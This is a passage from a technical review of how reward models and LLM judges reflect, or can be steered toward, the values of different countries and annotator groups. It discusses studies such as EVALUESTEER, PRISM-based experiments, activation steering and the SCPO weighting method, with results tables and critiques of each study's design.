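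GPT-4o chose the preferred responses and judged the results. It agreed with the team's own labels on 85.8% of test comparisons between secular and traditional responses, and on 78.3% of those between self-expression and survival. Zhang, Milli and colleagues argue that using the same judge throughout keeps the comparison fair, because its errors affect all three candidate sets. This argument supports the ranking well but the 70–90% figures less well, because a model can win by learning whatever cues GPT-4o associates with tradition, whether or not people who hold traditional values would like the answer. Responses written to contrast with one another probably also display their values more openly than ordinary answers do, which would make them easier to learn from but might teach the model an exaggerated version of those values.

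The team did not train separate reward models in this experiment. The same problem should still affect reward models, since Bradley-Terry training learns only from differences between the two responses in a pair. How much variety a reward model needs is unknown.

### Changing whose judgements count

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, varied the raters while keeping the responses the same. They had 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. An uncensored model wrote the responses under several instructions, including one to focus on empathy and one to answer as a believer in patriarchy, so the raters saw many contrasting responses.

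Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. Conservatives had 27% greater odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% greater odds than White participants. Country seemed to matter less. Germans' and Americans' ratings of toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity and stereotyping did not differ statistically significantly after controlling for age, gender, politics and ethnicity. However, comparing two rich Western countries is a weak test of the effect of culture. Members of the same group also disagreed with each other, with agreement on toxicity ranging from 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

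Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven language models on each group's ratings separately, with the same number of ratings from both groups in each comparison. They also varied how they recorded and combined the ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' responses:

| Change in the training data | Quality measured | Difference in score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
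| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Five-point ratings instead of agree or disagree | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| Every individual rating instead of the majority vote | Toxicity | −0.084 |

The annotators' identity had a small but measurable effect. Replacing the majority vote with the individual ratings changed toxicity more than twice as much as replacing men with women. Individual ratings also provide more training examples, but that is probably not the main reason for the larger change, because averaging the ratings for each response did almost as well as keeping them all. Group identity affected only the quality being rated. For instance, models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not become more or less emotionally aware.

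The differences in emotional awareness are harder to interpret. The scores come from GPT-4o-mini, so they measure how well the model trained on each group's ratings fits GPT-4o-mini's idea of emotional awareness. A model trained on Black participants' ratings could score lower and still seem more emotionally aware to Black users. Two human experts agreed with the automatic scores 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses, but this doesn't establish whose standard the scores reflect. Asking members of each group to judge the models would have been a better test of whether the training captured their preferences.

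### Can neutral conversations carry a country's opinions?

Ali and colleagues tested models on the same qualities that people had rated. Annotators' preferences on harmless subjects might also change a model's opinions on unrelated subjects, which would be more worrying. If British and Mexican annotators prefer different styles of answer to a travel question, a model trained on one group's preferences might also pick up that group's other attitudes.

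An informal experiment at Stanford tested for this effect and did not find it. It used PRISM conversations in which participants could talk about anything, and left out those about values and controversies. DPO on about 600 preference pairs per country produced four versions of a small Qwen model, one each for the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. The test compared the models' answers to international survey questions with those of people in the four countries.

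A model that had absorbed its annotators' opinions should match their country better than the others. The American and British versions did so by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the Mexican and Chilean versions matched their own countries worse than the others, by 0.016 and 0.033. None of these differences was statistically reliable. All four versions matched American and British opinion best, at around 0.74, which suggests that the lean comes from the base model or the survey questions.

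The American and British versions differed slightly in style. The American version used more colons and the British version more question marks. But only three of 22 measured features differed reliably, and chance alone would produce about one. A classifier guessing which version had produced a text was right 53% of the time.

This is weak evidence that the effect doesn't exist. The model had only half a billion parameters, 600 pairs is far fewer than Christian and colleagues needed to shift a base model's lean, and the candidate responses were independent samples. A larger experiment with more varied responses could find an effect. For now, there is no evidence that a developer who collects ordinary conversations from annotators in Mexico will get a model with Mexican views on religion or family.

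### Earlier comparisons of models before and after training

Before these controlled experiments, the main evidence came from comparing published versions of the same model at different stages of training. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, examined nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered, and calculated how much better each model matched the United States than each other country. For Llama 2, the American lead changed as follows:

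| Compared with | Before instruction and preference training | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jordan | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
| China | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Nigeria | −2.5 points | 3.5 points |

The other models showed similar trends, while their match with Germany and Australia did not change significantly relative to the United States. GPT-4 supplied the preferences for three of the four chat models in the study, so the change cannot simply be attributed to American annotators. Some of it may also come from how the match is measured, because chat training often makes a model's answers more decisive. As with Elle's audit, that alone can change how well the model's percentages match a divided population.

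A gap between groups can also open earlier in training, before anyone uses a reward model. In a test based on a word-guessing game, the untrained models did about equally badly with transcripts of American, Indian and Nigerian English. Training on example responses improved one Mistral model by 29 points on American English, 20 on Nigerian and 15 on Indian. The preference training that followed had much less effect. However, this test measures comprehension, not values.

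Ryan and colleagues also tested a reward model, Starling, directly. They had it score 181 countries as answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking closely matched Americans' opinions of the countries covered by Gallup polls, with a correlation of 0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for the 2023 poll. Here too, GPT-4 supplied the preference data, so a reward model can reproduce American attitudes without American annotators.

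The assistant trained with this reward model ranked countries much as the original Mistral model did, and its ranking had little in common with the reward model's. The comparison is inexact because Ryan and colleagues had to rank the language models' answers by probability and the reward model's by score. They suggest that the training prompts seldom asked for opinions about countries, so the reward model had few chances to influence those answers. If they are right, an audit of a reward model can find a real lean that never reaches users, but the assistant could pick up that lean if the training prompts changed.

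Because the study used published models, several things changed between versions, and Ryan and colleagues say they cannot identify which caused the shifts.

### How far reward models reflect their annotators

It is fair to say that a reward model reflects its annotators on choices like those in its training data, because it is trained to predict those choices. But its predictions combine many people's judgements, and even a diverse or representative group of annotators doesn't ensure that the model takes account of the differences among them (*Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, 2026).

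The base model has more influence on questions that the preference pairs rarely cover, and the annotators may have very little. Annotators also can't express a preference for a kind of answer they never see. A developer who replaces American annotators with Nigerian ones, but keeps the same base model and the same way of generating responses, should therefore expect the reward model to change less than the switch in annotators suggests.

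None of these experiments has traced the secular lean in EVALUESTEER to its source. The best-supported explanation is a shortage of traditional candidate responses, because Zhang, Milli and colleagues found, on the same value axis, that models failed to learn traditional preferences from independently sampled responses. But many of the labels behind current reward models come from AI judges, which could produce the same lean even with varied candidates. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train four reward models, one for each combination of responses (varied or unvaried) and labels (from people or an AI judge), and run EVALUESTEER on each.

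## Telling a reward model whose values to use

The easiest way to adapt a reward model to a culture is to add a description of the user to the prompt, without changing the model's weights. If this worked, one reward model could serve every country. But most reward models are trained on preference pairs that don't record the annotator's group, so they weren't trained to use such a description.

### Naming the user's group

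Elle tried three styles of steering prompt on the seven older reward models from the audit, using the OpinionQA survey questions. Each prompt named one trait of a target group, such as its region, income or religion. Elle then checked whether each model's percentages moved closer to that group's survey answers.

| Style | Example for people in the American South | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- |
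| Short biography | "I currently reside in the South." | 0.086 |
| Instruction to answer as a group member | "Answer the following question as if you currently resided in the South." | 0.148 |
| Survey question with its answer | "Which part of the United States do you currently live in? South." | 0.064 |

The effect sizes measure how consistently the match changed from one question to the next. By convention, 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium. All three effects were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but mainly because the test used so much data. Elle's test statistics are consistent with about 3,450 paired measurements, which is the number that 493 questions and seven reward models would give. With that many pairs, any effect above about 0.06 is significant at this level.

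An effect size also doesn't show whether the match got better or worse. Most of the reward models matched the target group slightly less well with the added text. The prompts did not reliably reduce stereotyping either. Of the five reward models that Elle also steered on StereoSet, two rewarded stereotyped sentences more often with the prompts, one rewarded them less often, and two barely changed.

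Part of the explanation may be that classifiers are trained on pairs without user descriptions. The words "I currently reside in the South" change the percentages only if they raise the rewards of some answers more than others, and such training does little to teach a classifier that effect. A single trait is also a weak clue to a person's opinions. Southerners disagree on many questions, so even a model that used the description perfectly might change its percentages only slightly.

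### Listing the user's values

Ghate and colleagues gave their six reward models much more direct information. In EVALUESTEER, the full profile contains about 200 statements from one person's World Values Survey answers, plus four statements about the style of reply the user prefers. The reward model has to pick the reply that suits this user. For the best-performing model, the full profile raised accuracy from 42% to just under 75%, on a benchmark where guessing scores 50%. When the prompt contained only the statements relevant to the question, accuracy was over 99%.

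To use the full profile, a judge has to find the relevant line among many others. In one example, the user asks, "Should I believe in God?" One reply suggests that people can also find meaning in relationships, hobbies or humanism, while the other describes faith as a source of purpose and strength. The line "God is not important in my life" determines which reply fits the profile, but it comes after a long series of statements about unwelcome neighbours, immigration, crime and trust in bodies such as the World Bank. Other lines could mislead a judge, such as one about religion making sense of life after death.

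The drop from 99% to 75% suggests that the main difficulty is finding the relevant value in the profile, since a judge given only the relevant statements almost always picks the right reply. But the benchmark partly guarantees the higher figure, because it excludes any conversation that GPT-4.1 got wrong when given only those statements. This filter shows that a strong model can recognise the correct reply, but not that a much smaller one, such as Llama 3.1 8B, could apply the right value even if it found it.

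The profiles may also be harder than average. For each combination of values, the team chose the respondent whose answers varied most, so many of the imaginary users hold opinions that don't fit together neatly. The user in the example would not want immigrants as neighbours but thinks same-sex couples make equally good parents. Real people often hold such mixed opinions, and a judge that relies on a general impression that someone is "traditional" or "liberal" will misjudge them.

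### Reasoning helps some judges

Ghate and colleagues also had the four LLM judges reason step by step before choosing, first picking out the parts of the profile that mattered. The following results are for the full profile, with an instruction to put values before style:

| Reward model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 67% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 70% |
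| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 54% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B (classifier) | 56% | Cannot reason in text |

These figures are for replies that differed in length, confidence or reading difficulty. Accuracy was usually a few points lower when the replies differed in warmth.

Reasoning helped GPT-4.1-Mini mostly when the prompt included the user's values, which fits the idea that the hard part is finding the relevant ones. In one case, without reasoning, it chose a reply that affirmed faith for a user who did not consider God important. With reasoning, it quoted the relevant statement and chose the secular reply. Gemini's result is a poor guide to what reasoning can do, because the team had switched off its built-in thinking and capped its output at 800 tokens. Ghate and colleagues suspect that Llama could not identify which values were relevant, in which case writing more would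 only give it more chances to make mistakes.

Accuracy was 1 to 2 points higher for secular users than for traditional ones, a surprisingly small gap for models that clearly favour secular replies by default. A third of the comparisons involve only style, which narrows the gap, but this default preference still seems to explain few of the errors.

### Style wins over values

Reward models have a larger problem when one reply has the right values in the wrong style and the other has the wrong values in the right style. When the prompt didn't specify which mattered more, the models chose the reply with the right style about two times in three, 33 percentage points more often than the other reply. The gap was largest, at 47 points, for a classifier built on Qwen.

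The preference for style remained significant when Ghate and colleagues cut the value statements from 200 to four, at least one of them relevant. They were testing whether the preference arose because the four style statements were clear and easier to use than 200 about values. Explicitly instructing the models to put values first raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini by less than a point and lowered Llama's by nearly two.

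Whether this counts as a mistake depends on the user. PRISM participants cited helpfulness far more often than their values, so some people would prefer a well-written reply they mildly disagree with to a badly written one they endorse. Failing to follow the explicit instruction is harder to defend, because a developer who wants a judge to apply a country's values has to be able to tell it to put those values first.

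### Why the two studies disagree

Elle concluded that prompts hardly steer reward models, while Ghate and colleagues found that they help a good deal but not enough. The type of model accounts for much of the difference. All seven of Elle's reward models are older and were built to score or rank responses. Four of the six models in EVALUESTEER are instruction-tuned chat models, including the two best performers. The Skywork-Llama classifier scored between 52% and 59% with a full profile, which is close to guessing and consistent with Elle's results.

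The prompts also differ. Elle named a group and left the model to infer what its members think, while EVALUESTEER lists the opinions. Elle's prompts also either describe the respondent or ask the model to play one, while EVALUESTEER asks the judge to predict which reply "this specific user" would prefer. Results from newer language models suggest that this last difference matters.

### Country prompts in newer language models

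*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models that could all serve as judges. The models did not judge anyone else's responses but answered 101 World Values Survey questions themselves, in 13 combinations of country and language, such as Egypt in Arabic and Kenya in English.

Each question appeared in four versions. One was only in the country's language, with no mention of the country. The others added "I am from Egypt", "Answer as if you are from Egypt", or "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" The team measured the distance between the model's answer and the real distribution of answers in that country, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then calculated how much closer each version came than the same question in English with no country named:

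| Language model | Local language only | User's country | Answer as a person from there | Predict a person's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three country prompts worked about equally well. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, prediction beat role-play in all 13 settings. Translating the question barely helped and often made the match worse, so prompting a judge in a culture's language may not bring its judgments closer to that culture's values.

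The best prompt reduced the distance between GPT-5.4's answers and the target from 0.343 to 0.270, closing only about a fifth of the gap. No model could have closed it completely, because the number of responses works out at one per question in each setting, and a single answer can't match a divided population. If a country splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, even the better answer is 0.4 away. The best prompt therefore closed more than a fifth of the avoidable gap.

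The models did best where a country differs sharply, and in well-known ways, from the English-speaking default. Predictions for Jordan improved most for three of the four models, and religiosity was the easiest subject for all four. Predictions for Britain, Canada and the United States improved least, partly because the default answers were already closer to theirs. Trust in institutions was much harder to predict. GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust in India than Indians report and failed to predict the high level of trust in China. It also predicted that Argentines and Colombians would be more optimistic about science than the world average, when they are less so. A judge steered by country would probably have similar strengths and weaknesses, predicting well whether a Jordanian user wants religious advice but badly whether an Indian user trusts the courts.

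Wedgwood and colleagues also tried three smaller models built for particular languages, but none beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini at predicting local answers. With the prediction prompt, the match between Jais, an Arabic model, and the Arab countries fell by 0.022 from its starting point, while GPT-5.4's rose by 0.114 from its English default. The local models may have done worse because they are far smaller. The large models may also be partly recalling the survey's published results, which would help less with user questions that haven't appeared in any survey.

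### Changing activations instead of words

Developers with access to a model's internals can steer it without relying on how it reads a prompt. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer builds on. In activation steering, researchers find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to some trait, then add it while the model is running:

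h′ = h + α · v

Here h is the layer's normal activation, v is the steering direction, and α sets the steering strength. A negative α steers in the opposite direction.

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) used this method to move three small models along the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. They turned ten survey questions into 600 everyday dilemmas with two options each. In one, the choice is whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. To find v, they ran each training dilemma through the model twice, once with the secular option and once with the traditional one, and averaged the differences in activations. They did the same for survival and self-expression. They then measured how much probability each model gave to each option in held-out dilemmas.

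The targets were Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. The team compared activation steering with prompting the models using either a single line ("You are a person living in Vietnam") or a profile written from the country's average survey answers. The profile generally worked better than the single line, but neither prompt brought the Llama model significantly closer to the targets. Combining the profile with activation steering brought all three models closer, on average, than either method alone.

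Steering a model one unit along the intended axis also moved it 0.72 to 0.81 units along the other. The two axes are also correlated across countries, at 0.47, so the models may have learned a real pattern. But the pattern doesn't fit the 17% of respondents in the survey data behind EVALUESTEER who are secular and survival-minded, or the 13% who are traditional but favour self-expression. Steering a model toward these people's position on one axis pushes it away from their position on the other. Adding the country profile reduced this side effect from 0.72 to 0.53 in Llama but made much less difference in the other two models.

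The models also lost some general ability when steered. With one of the combined methods, accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 61% to 53% for Gemma, the most steerable model, and from 73% to 70% for Qwen. An 8-point loss is serious for a reward model that also has to detect factual errors.

Dang and colleagues chose α to minimise the distance to each country's position on the map, so the method needs survey data for the target country and steers toward that country's average. It is only partly established that the dilemmas measure the same values as the survey. When 65 Vietnamese people answered both, their survey answers significantly predicted their choices for six of the ten questions. The models also chose what they would do, rather than judging replies as a reward model does. Classifier reward models have activations too, so the method could in principle work on them, but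 this would need to be tested.

### How training can make a model harder to steer

A judge's ability to follow a steering prompt may depend on how its developer trained it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained language models toward one side of a cultural disagreement and measured the effect on the other. They used GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and the newer Gemma 4, with questions about everyday decisions that each had two reasonable answers at opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism versus collectivism.

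Before this training, the models could follow an instruction to answer from either side. This supports the interpretation of EVALUESTEER that models can easily apply a value once the prompt names it, and the evidence doesn't depend on that benchmark's filter. As training went on, the models gave the favoured side's answer by default on nearly every question, including questions about work and family, which the training had left out. They also became worse at answering from the other side when explicitly prompted to. A weaker penalty for moving away from the original model made this decline worse.

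Dierking and colleagues then asked whether steering failed because the models could not identify the other side's answer or because they could identify it but did not give it. They showed a model the two answers with a description of one value and asked which answer expressed it. The model failed this test on most of the questions where steering failed. This matters for reward models because a steered judge has to recognise which of two responses fits a stated value.

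Further training on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost steerability but left most of the default lean in place. A developer could therefore make a judge easier to steer without first deciding what its neutral position should be. The experiment used far more one-sided training than a commercial model would normally receive, so it shows how steerability can disappear but not how much current judges have lost.

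The models in EVALUESTEER date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are much better at finding a relevant line in a long text, so the 75% figure is probably too low for the best current judges. The preference for style seems less likely to fade by itself, because the models showed it even when the relevant line was easy to find.

### From a steered judge to an assistant

A judge that passes these tests might still train a poor assistant. EVALUESTEER defines the correct reply by the user's survey answers, but nobody asked the respondents which reply they would choose. Yao and colleagues found that questionnaire answers are a poor guide to people's priorities in a concrete situation, so a judge could score 100% on EVALUESTEER and still often choose replies that the real person would reject.

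None of these studies trained an assistant on a steered judge's scores. The most useful missing experiment would be to train two assistants with the same judge, adding a country profile to the judge's prompt for only one of them, and have people in that country compare the answers without knowing which assistant wrote each one.

The kind of mistakes a judge makes could matter as much as how many it makes. If a judge with 75% accuracy made its mistakes at random, they would mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, and the assistant would still learn the right preference, only more slowly. Consistent mistakes would not cancel out, so a judge that picks the user's preferred style over the user's values two times in three would train an assistant to adopt a Jordanian user's preferred tone and length while still giving advice that the user's family would find strange.

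## Training a reward model on one country's preferences

If describing a country in the prompt does not work well enough, a developer can fine-tune the reward model on preference pairs from people who live there. But outside Britain and the United States, PRISM has only a few dozen participants per country. Most of their choices probably reflect a preference for clear or accurate answers, which a general reward model has already learned. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to identify the country-specific choices and train mainly on those.

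### Filtering and weighting

Their method, SCPO, relies on a global reward model, meaning one trained on broad preference data. For every pair that someone in the target country has judged, the global model scores both responses. The gap between the two scores is

gap = r_global(chosen) − r_global(rejected)

A positive gap means that the global model would have made the same choice. SCPO uses the gap first to filter the pairs. It keeps a pair only if the global model gives the country's choice a probability below a threshold τ:

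1 / (1 + e^(−gap)) < τ

With τ = 0.5, only the pairs on which the country and the global model disagree remain. SCPO then gives each remaining pair a weight:

W = min(e^(gap / β), 1)

The weight falls as the disagreement grows, and a smaller β makes it fall faster. The new reward model, r, learns from the usual Bradley-Terry loss multiplied by this weight:

loss = −W · log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

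Here are three pairs with τ = 0.5 and β = 1:

| Gap | Global model's probability for the country's choice | Kept? | Weight | Push in ordinary training | Push in SCPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | 73% | No | – | 0.27 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 45% | Yes | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| −3 | 5% | Yes | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The last two columns are not in the paper but follow from its formulas. They show how strongly each pair pushes the two rewards apart at the start of training, when the new model is still a copy of the global one. In ordinary training, the push is 1 minus the probability in the second column, so the pairs that the model gets most wrong have the most influence. In SCPO with β = 1, the push from a disagreeing pair equals that probability, so the most influential pairs are those the global model scores almost equally.

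Oh and colleagues call strong disagreement "divergence". In their formulas and examples, a pair is divergent when the global model gives the country's choice a low probability. Their verbal definition instead requires a high probability, which would mean that the two agree, so it is probably a slip.

### Results in seven countries

The team trained a separate reward model for each of seven countries in PRISM: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They left out countries with 20 or fewer participants, as well as the United States and the United Kingdom, whose preferences they treat as the majority's. In each country, 85% of participants supplied the training pairs and the other 15% the test pairs.

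They ran the experiment with two global models and used each as a starting point for training. One was a small, older model from the OpenAssistant project, and the other was the 8-billion-parameter reward model from Tülu 3. For comparison, they fine-tuned each model on all of a country's pairs in the ordinary way, and also tried an "inverse" weighting that emphasises strong disagreement. Under inverse weighting, the pair with a gap of −3 would get a weight of about 20 instead of 0.05.

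| Method | Average accuracy, OpenAssistant | Average accuracy, Tülu 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global model without further training | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 39.1% |
| Inverse weighting only | 56.6% | 61.8% |
| SCPO weighting only | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| SCPO, filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| The same, with tuned settings | 63.4% | 61.8% |

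With OpenAssistant, tuned SCPO gained 4.9 points over the global model, but ordinary fine-tuning alone gained 3.6. Tuned SCPO beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.3 to 2.5 points in five countries and did slightly worse in Chile and New Zealand.

With Tülu 3, the best version gained less than half a point over the global model, and adding the filter made the results worse. Oh and colleagues suggest that the larger model overfitted because only about a third of the pairs remained after filtering. But ordinary fine-tuning used all the pairs and still gained only 0.3 points. Tülu 3 may already have learned most of what OpenAssistant learned from the new data. Without country-specific training, it was slightly more accurate than OpenAssistant was after ordinary fine-tuning. If OpenAssistant had mainly been learning about Chile or Canada, Tülu 3 should have had about as much left to learn, despite being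 the stronger general model.

The paper does not report how well each country's model predicts other countries' choices, such as how the Chilean model does on Canadian choices. If each model did about equally well everywhere, it would have learned what PRISM participants like in general.

The test sets are also small. The published percentages imply 122 test pairs for Mexico and 462 for Chile, and each set comes from only a handful of people, 15% of a few dozen participants. Even if the 122 Mexican pairs were independent of one another, accuracy on them would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The paper's headline gain of "up to 7 points" over ordinary fine-tuning comes from Mexico. Its error figures measure only how much the results vary when the training data are shuffled, so they don't reflect this uncertainty. Of the nine values of τ the team tried, the tuned value of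 0.7 did best on the test pairs, so the 63.4% is probably a little high.

### What the model learns and what it forgets

Oh and colleagues also measured accuracy on only those test pairs where the country's choice and the global model disagree. The global model gets all of these wrong by definition, and gets all the others right. Its overall accuracy of 58.6% is therefore also the share of pairs on which it agrees with the country. This makes it possible to estimate each trained model's accuracy on the agreeing pairs, which the paper does not report:

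accuracy on agreeing pairs = (overall accuracy − 0.414 × accuracy on disagreeing pairs) / 0.586

The last three columns of the table below, for OpenAssistant, are based on this estimate. They are approximate because they use averages over the seven countries.

| Method | Overall | Disagreeing pairs | Agreeing pairs | Mistakes corrected, per 100 pairs | Mistakes added, per 100 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
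| Global model | 58.6% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| SCPO weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% | 92% | 8 | 5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.1% | 27.4% | 87% | 11 | 8 |
| Tuned SCPO | 63.4% | 28.7% | 88% | 12 | 7 |
| Untuned SCPO | 62.7% | 40.6% | 78% | 17 | 13 |
| Inverse weighting only | 56.6% | 46.7% | 64% | 19 | 21 |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% | 35% | 26 | 38 |

Every method corrects some of the global model's mistakes and adds new ones. Filtering alone corrects the most, but it adds so many new ones that the resulting model does worse than guessing. Because this model is trained only on pairs that the global model got wrong, it learns to reverse the global model's judgements, including the correct ones.

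The filter also removed useful training data. In one case, an Israeli participant asked how to mow a lawn and gave 100 points to a set of instructions and 12 to a response that read as if another user had written it, complaining about not having much money for a mower. The global model also strongly preferred the instructions, so the filter removed the pair. The pair contains no information about Israel, but it teaches a reward model to prefer responses that answer the question.

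Tuned SCPO avoids much of this damage partly because its filter is less strict. With τ = 0.7, it also keeps pairs on which the global model agrees with the country by up to 0.85 points, and gives them full weight. These make up about 30% of the pairs it trains on. The effect of the threshold is clear when the team varies it:

| τ | Pairs kept | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on disagreeing pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
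| 0.1 | 11% | 45.6% | 53.7% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 54.7% | 49.4% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 61.0% | 36.9% |
| 0.7 | 58% | 63.7% | 29.0% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 61.3% | 20.8% |

A developer can therefore choose how closely the reward model follows the country's preferences where they differ from the global model's, but there is a trade-off with how well it judges ordinary answers. None of the settings did both well. At the setting with the best overall accuracy, the reward model still sided with the global model in about seven out of ten disagreements. It did only 1.3 points better than ordinary fine-tuning on these pairs, so most of SCPO's improvement does not come from better predicting the country's distinctive choices.

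A score of 29% is less bad than it sounds, though, because people in the same country also disagree with each other. Suppose 100 Chileans judge the same pair of responses, 70 choose response A, and the global model also prefers A. The 30 who chose B would all count as disagreeing with the global model, and a reward model that predicted the Chilean majority perfectly would get all 30 wrong. PRISM has only one participant per conversation, so nobody can tell which disagreements reflect a country's preferences and which reflect one person's.

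### Does the choice of pairs matter?

Discarding data can sometimes improve training regardless of which data is discarded, so the team also tested a random filter that kept the same share of pairs as SCPO's filter, 58%, and left the weighting unchanged. Average accuracy was 63.7% with SCPO's filter, 61.1% with no filter and 60.3% with the random filter. On the disagreeing pairs, accuracy was 29.0% with SCPO's filter and 20.6% with the random one. Using the global model to select pairs therefore helps, at least with OpenAssistant.

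Oh and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the filter finds culturally distinctive preferences. The method could also work because it concentrates training on pairs whose responses the model scores similarly. The filter removes pairs that the model already gets right with confidence, and the weighting reduces the influence of those it gets badly wrong. This could help with any new set of preferences, so seven random groups of Americans would make a useful control.

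The paper also describes SCPO as up to 280% more data-efficient than training on all the pairs. This reduces computation but not annotation, because a developer has to collect a country's choices before the filter can compare them with the global model's.

### The survey test

In a second test, the team compared the OpenAssistant models' scores with each country's answers in GlobalOpinionQA, much as Elle did with American surveys. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the average rose from 83.0 for the global model to 89.7 for SCPO:

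| Country | Global model | SCPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chile | 83.0 | 92.6 |
| Australia | 82.1 | 81.8 |
| Mexico | 84.0 | 92.5 |
| Canada | 82.9 | 91.9 |

Gains of 8 or 9 points in three countries would be impressive, but the team included only countries where SCPO had already done well on PRISM. GlobalOpinionQA has no data for South Africa, and they left out New Zealand and Israel because ordinary fine-tuning had beaten SCPO there. (In Israel, the tuned version of SCPO did better than ordinary fine-tuning.)

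The results also don't include a score for ordinary fine-tuning, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from filtering and weighting. They don't show whether the Chilean model matches Chileans better than it matches Canadians, either. Some of the gain could come just from rewards being closer together, the same problem as in Elle's audit, because SCPO gives the most weight to pairs that the global model scores almost equally.

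### Noise, culture, or a mistake by the global model

The most debatable part of SCPO is that it gives almost no weight to choices that strongly disagree with the global model. Suppose the global model scores advice about care homes 3 points above advice about looking after an ageing father at home. If people in the target country consistently prefer the second response, each of their choices has a weight of 0.05, so 20 of them count as much as one choice between two responses that the global model scores equally.

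Oh and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, they regard small disagreements as subtle but real cultural differences, while they think large ones contradict a strong global consensus and could make the model extreme. Second, they argue that a label is more likely to be a mistake if it contradicts the global model by a wide margin.

The second argument works only if people in the country share the global model's preferences, and whether they do is the question at issue. Suppose one label in ten is a random click, and people otherwise choose as the global model predicts. A label that picks a response the global model scores 3 points lower then has a 54% chance of being a random click, compared with 11% when the gap is 0.2 points. But if 80% of people in the country prefer the response scored 3 points lower, the chance that a label picking it is a random click falls to about 6%.

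The paper's examples suggest that many strong disagreements are noise. The most divergent responses include a rambling, profane reply about Christmas, an answer about cheesecake that ends in computer code, and a blunt remark about who supports New Zealand's National Party. A developer would not want a reward model to learn much from these.

In other cases, the global model is wrong. A Canadian participant who asked whether they were too old to learn Japanese preferred a response that answered the question to one that began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language". The global model scored the rejected response 6.25 points higher. With β = 1, SCPO would give this pair a weight of 0.002, although the label is sensible and not particularly Canadian. A South African participant preferred an answer that gave the number of countries with the death penalty to one that said it was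 hard to give a number. The filter also counts this choice as distinctive, but people anywhere might agree with it. Oh and colleagues note that many of the pairs SCPO emphasises differ in tone, style or depth, and say that the disagreeing pairs should not be taken as a country's authentic values.

The team's tests of β support the idea that strong disagreements contain a lot of noise. Raising β from 1.1 to 4 increases the weight of a pair with a gap of −3 from 0.07 to 0.47. Accuracy on the disagreeing pairs rose from 31.2% to 37.9%, but overall accuracy fell from 63.8% to 60.6%. Only New Zealand had its best result at β = 4.

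This evidence is limited because different people supplied the test pairs and the training pairs. If a third of a country strongly held an unusual view, it might appear in the training data but hardly at all among a few test participants, and would look like noise. The best test would be to have ten or more people in a country judge the same pairs. If nearly all of them contradict the global model, the disagreement is real, and SCPO's weighting would suppress what the developer wanted to learn. Community Alignment has enough annotators per prompt for such a test, though not in any of SCPO's seven countries.

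### Learning from other groups

SCPO trains a separate model for each country, so the Chilean model learns nothing from Mexican participants. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) instead uses many groups to train a model to adapt to a new group.

GPO adds a small module to a language model. The language model converts each question and answer into a list of numbers. The module receives a few of these lists, along with the share of a group that chose each answer, and predicts the shares for other answers. It is trained on one group after another, using some of each group's answers to predict the rest. It can then adapt to a new group from a few examples without further training. In principle, its predictions can replace a reward model's scores in best-of-N or reinforcement learning.

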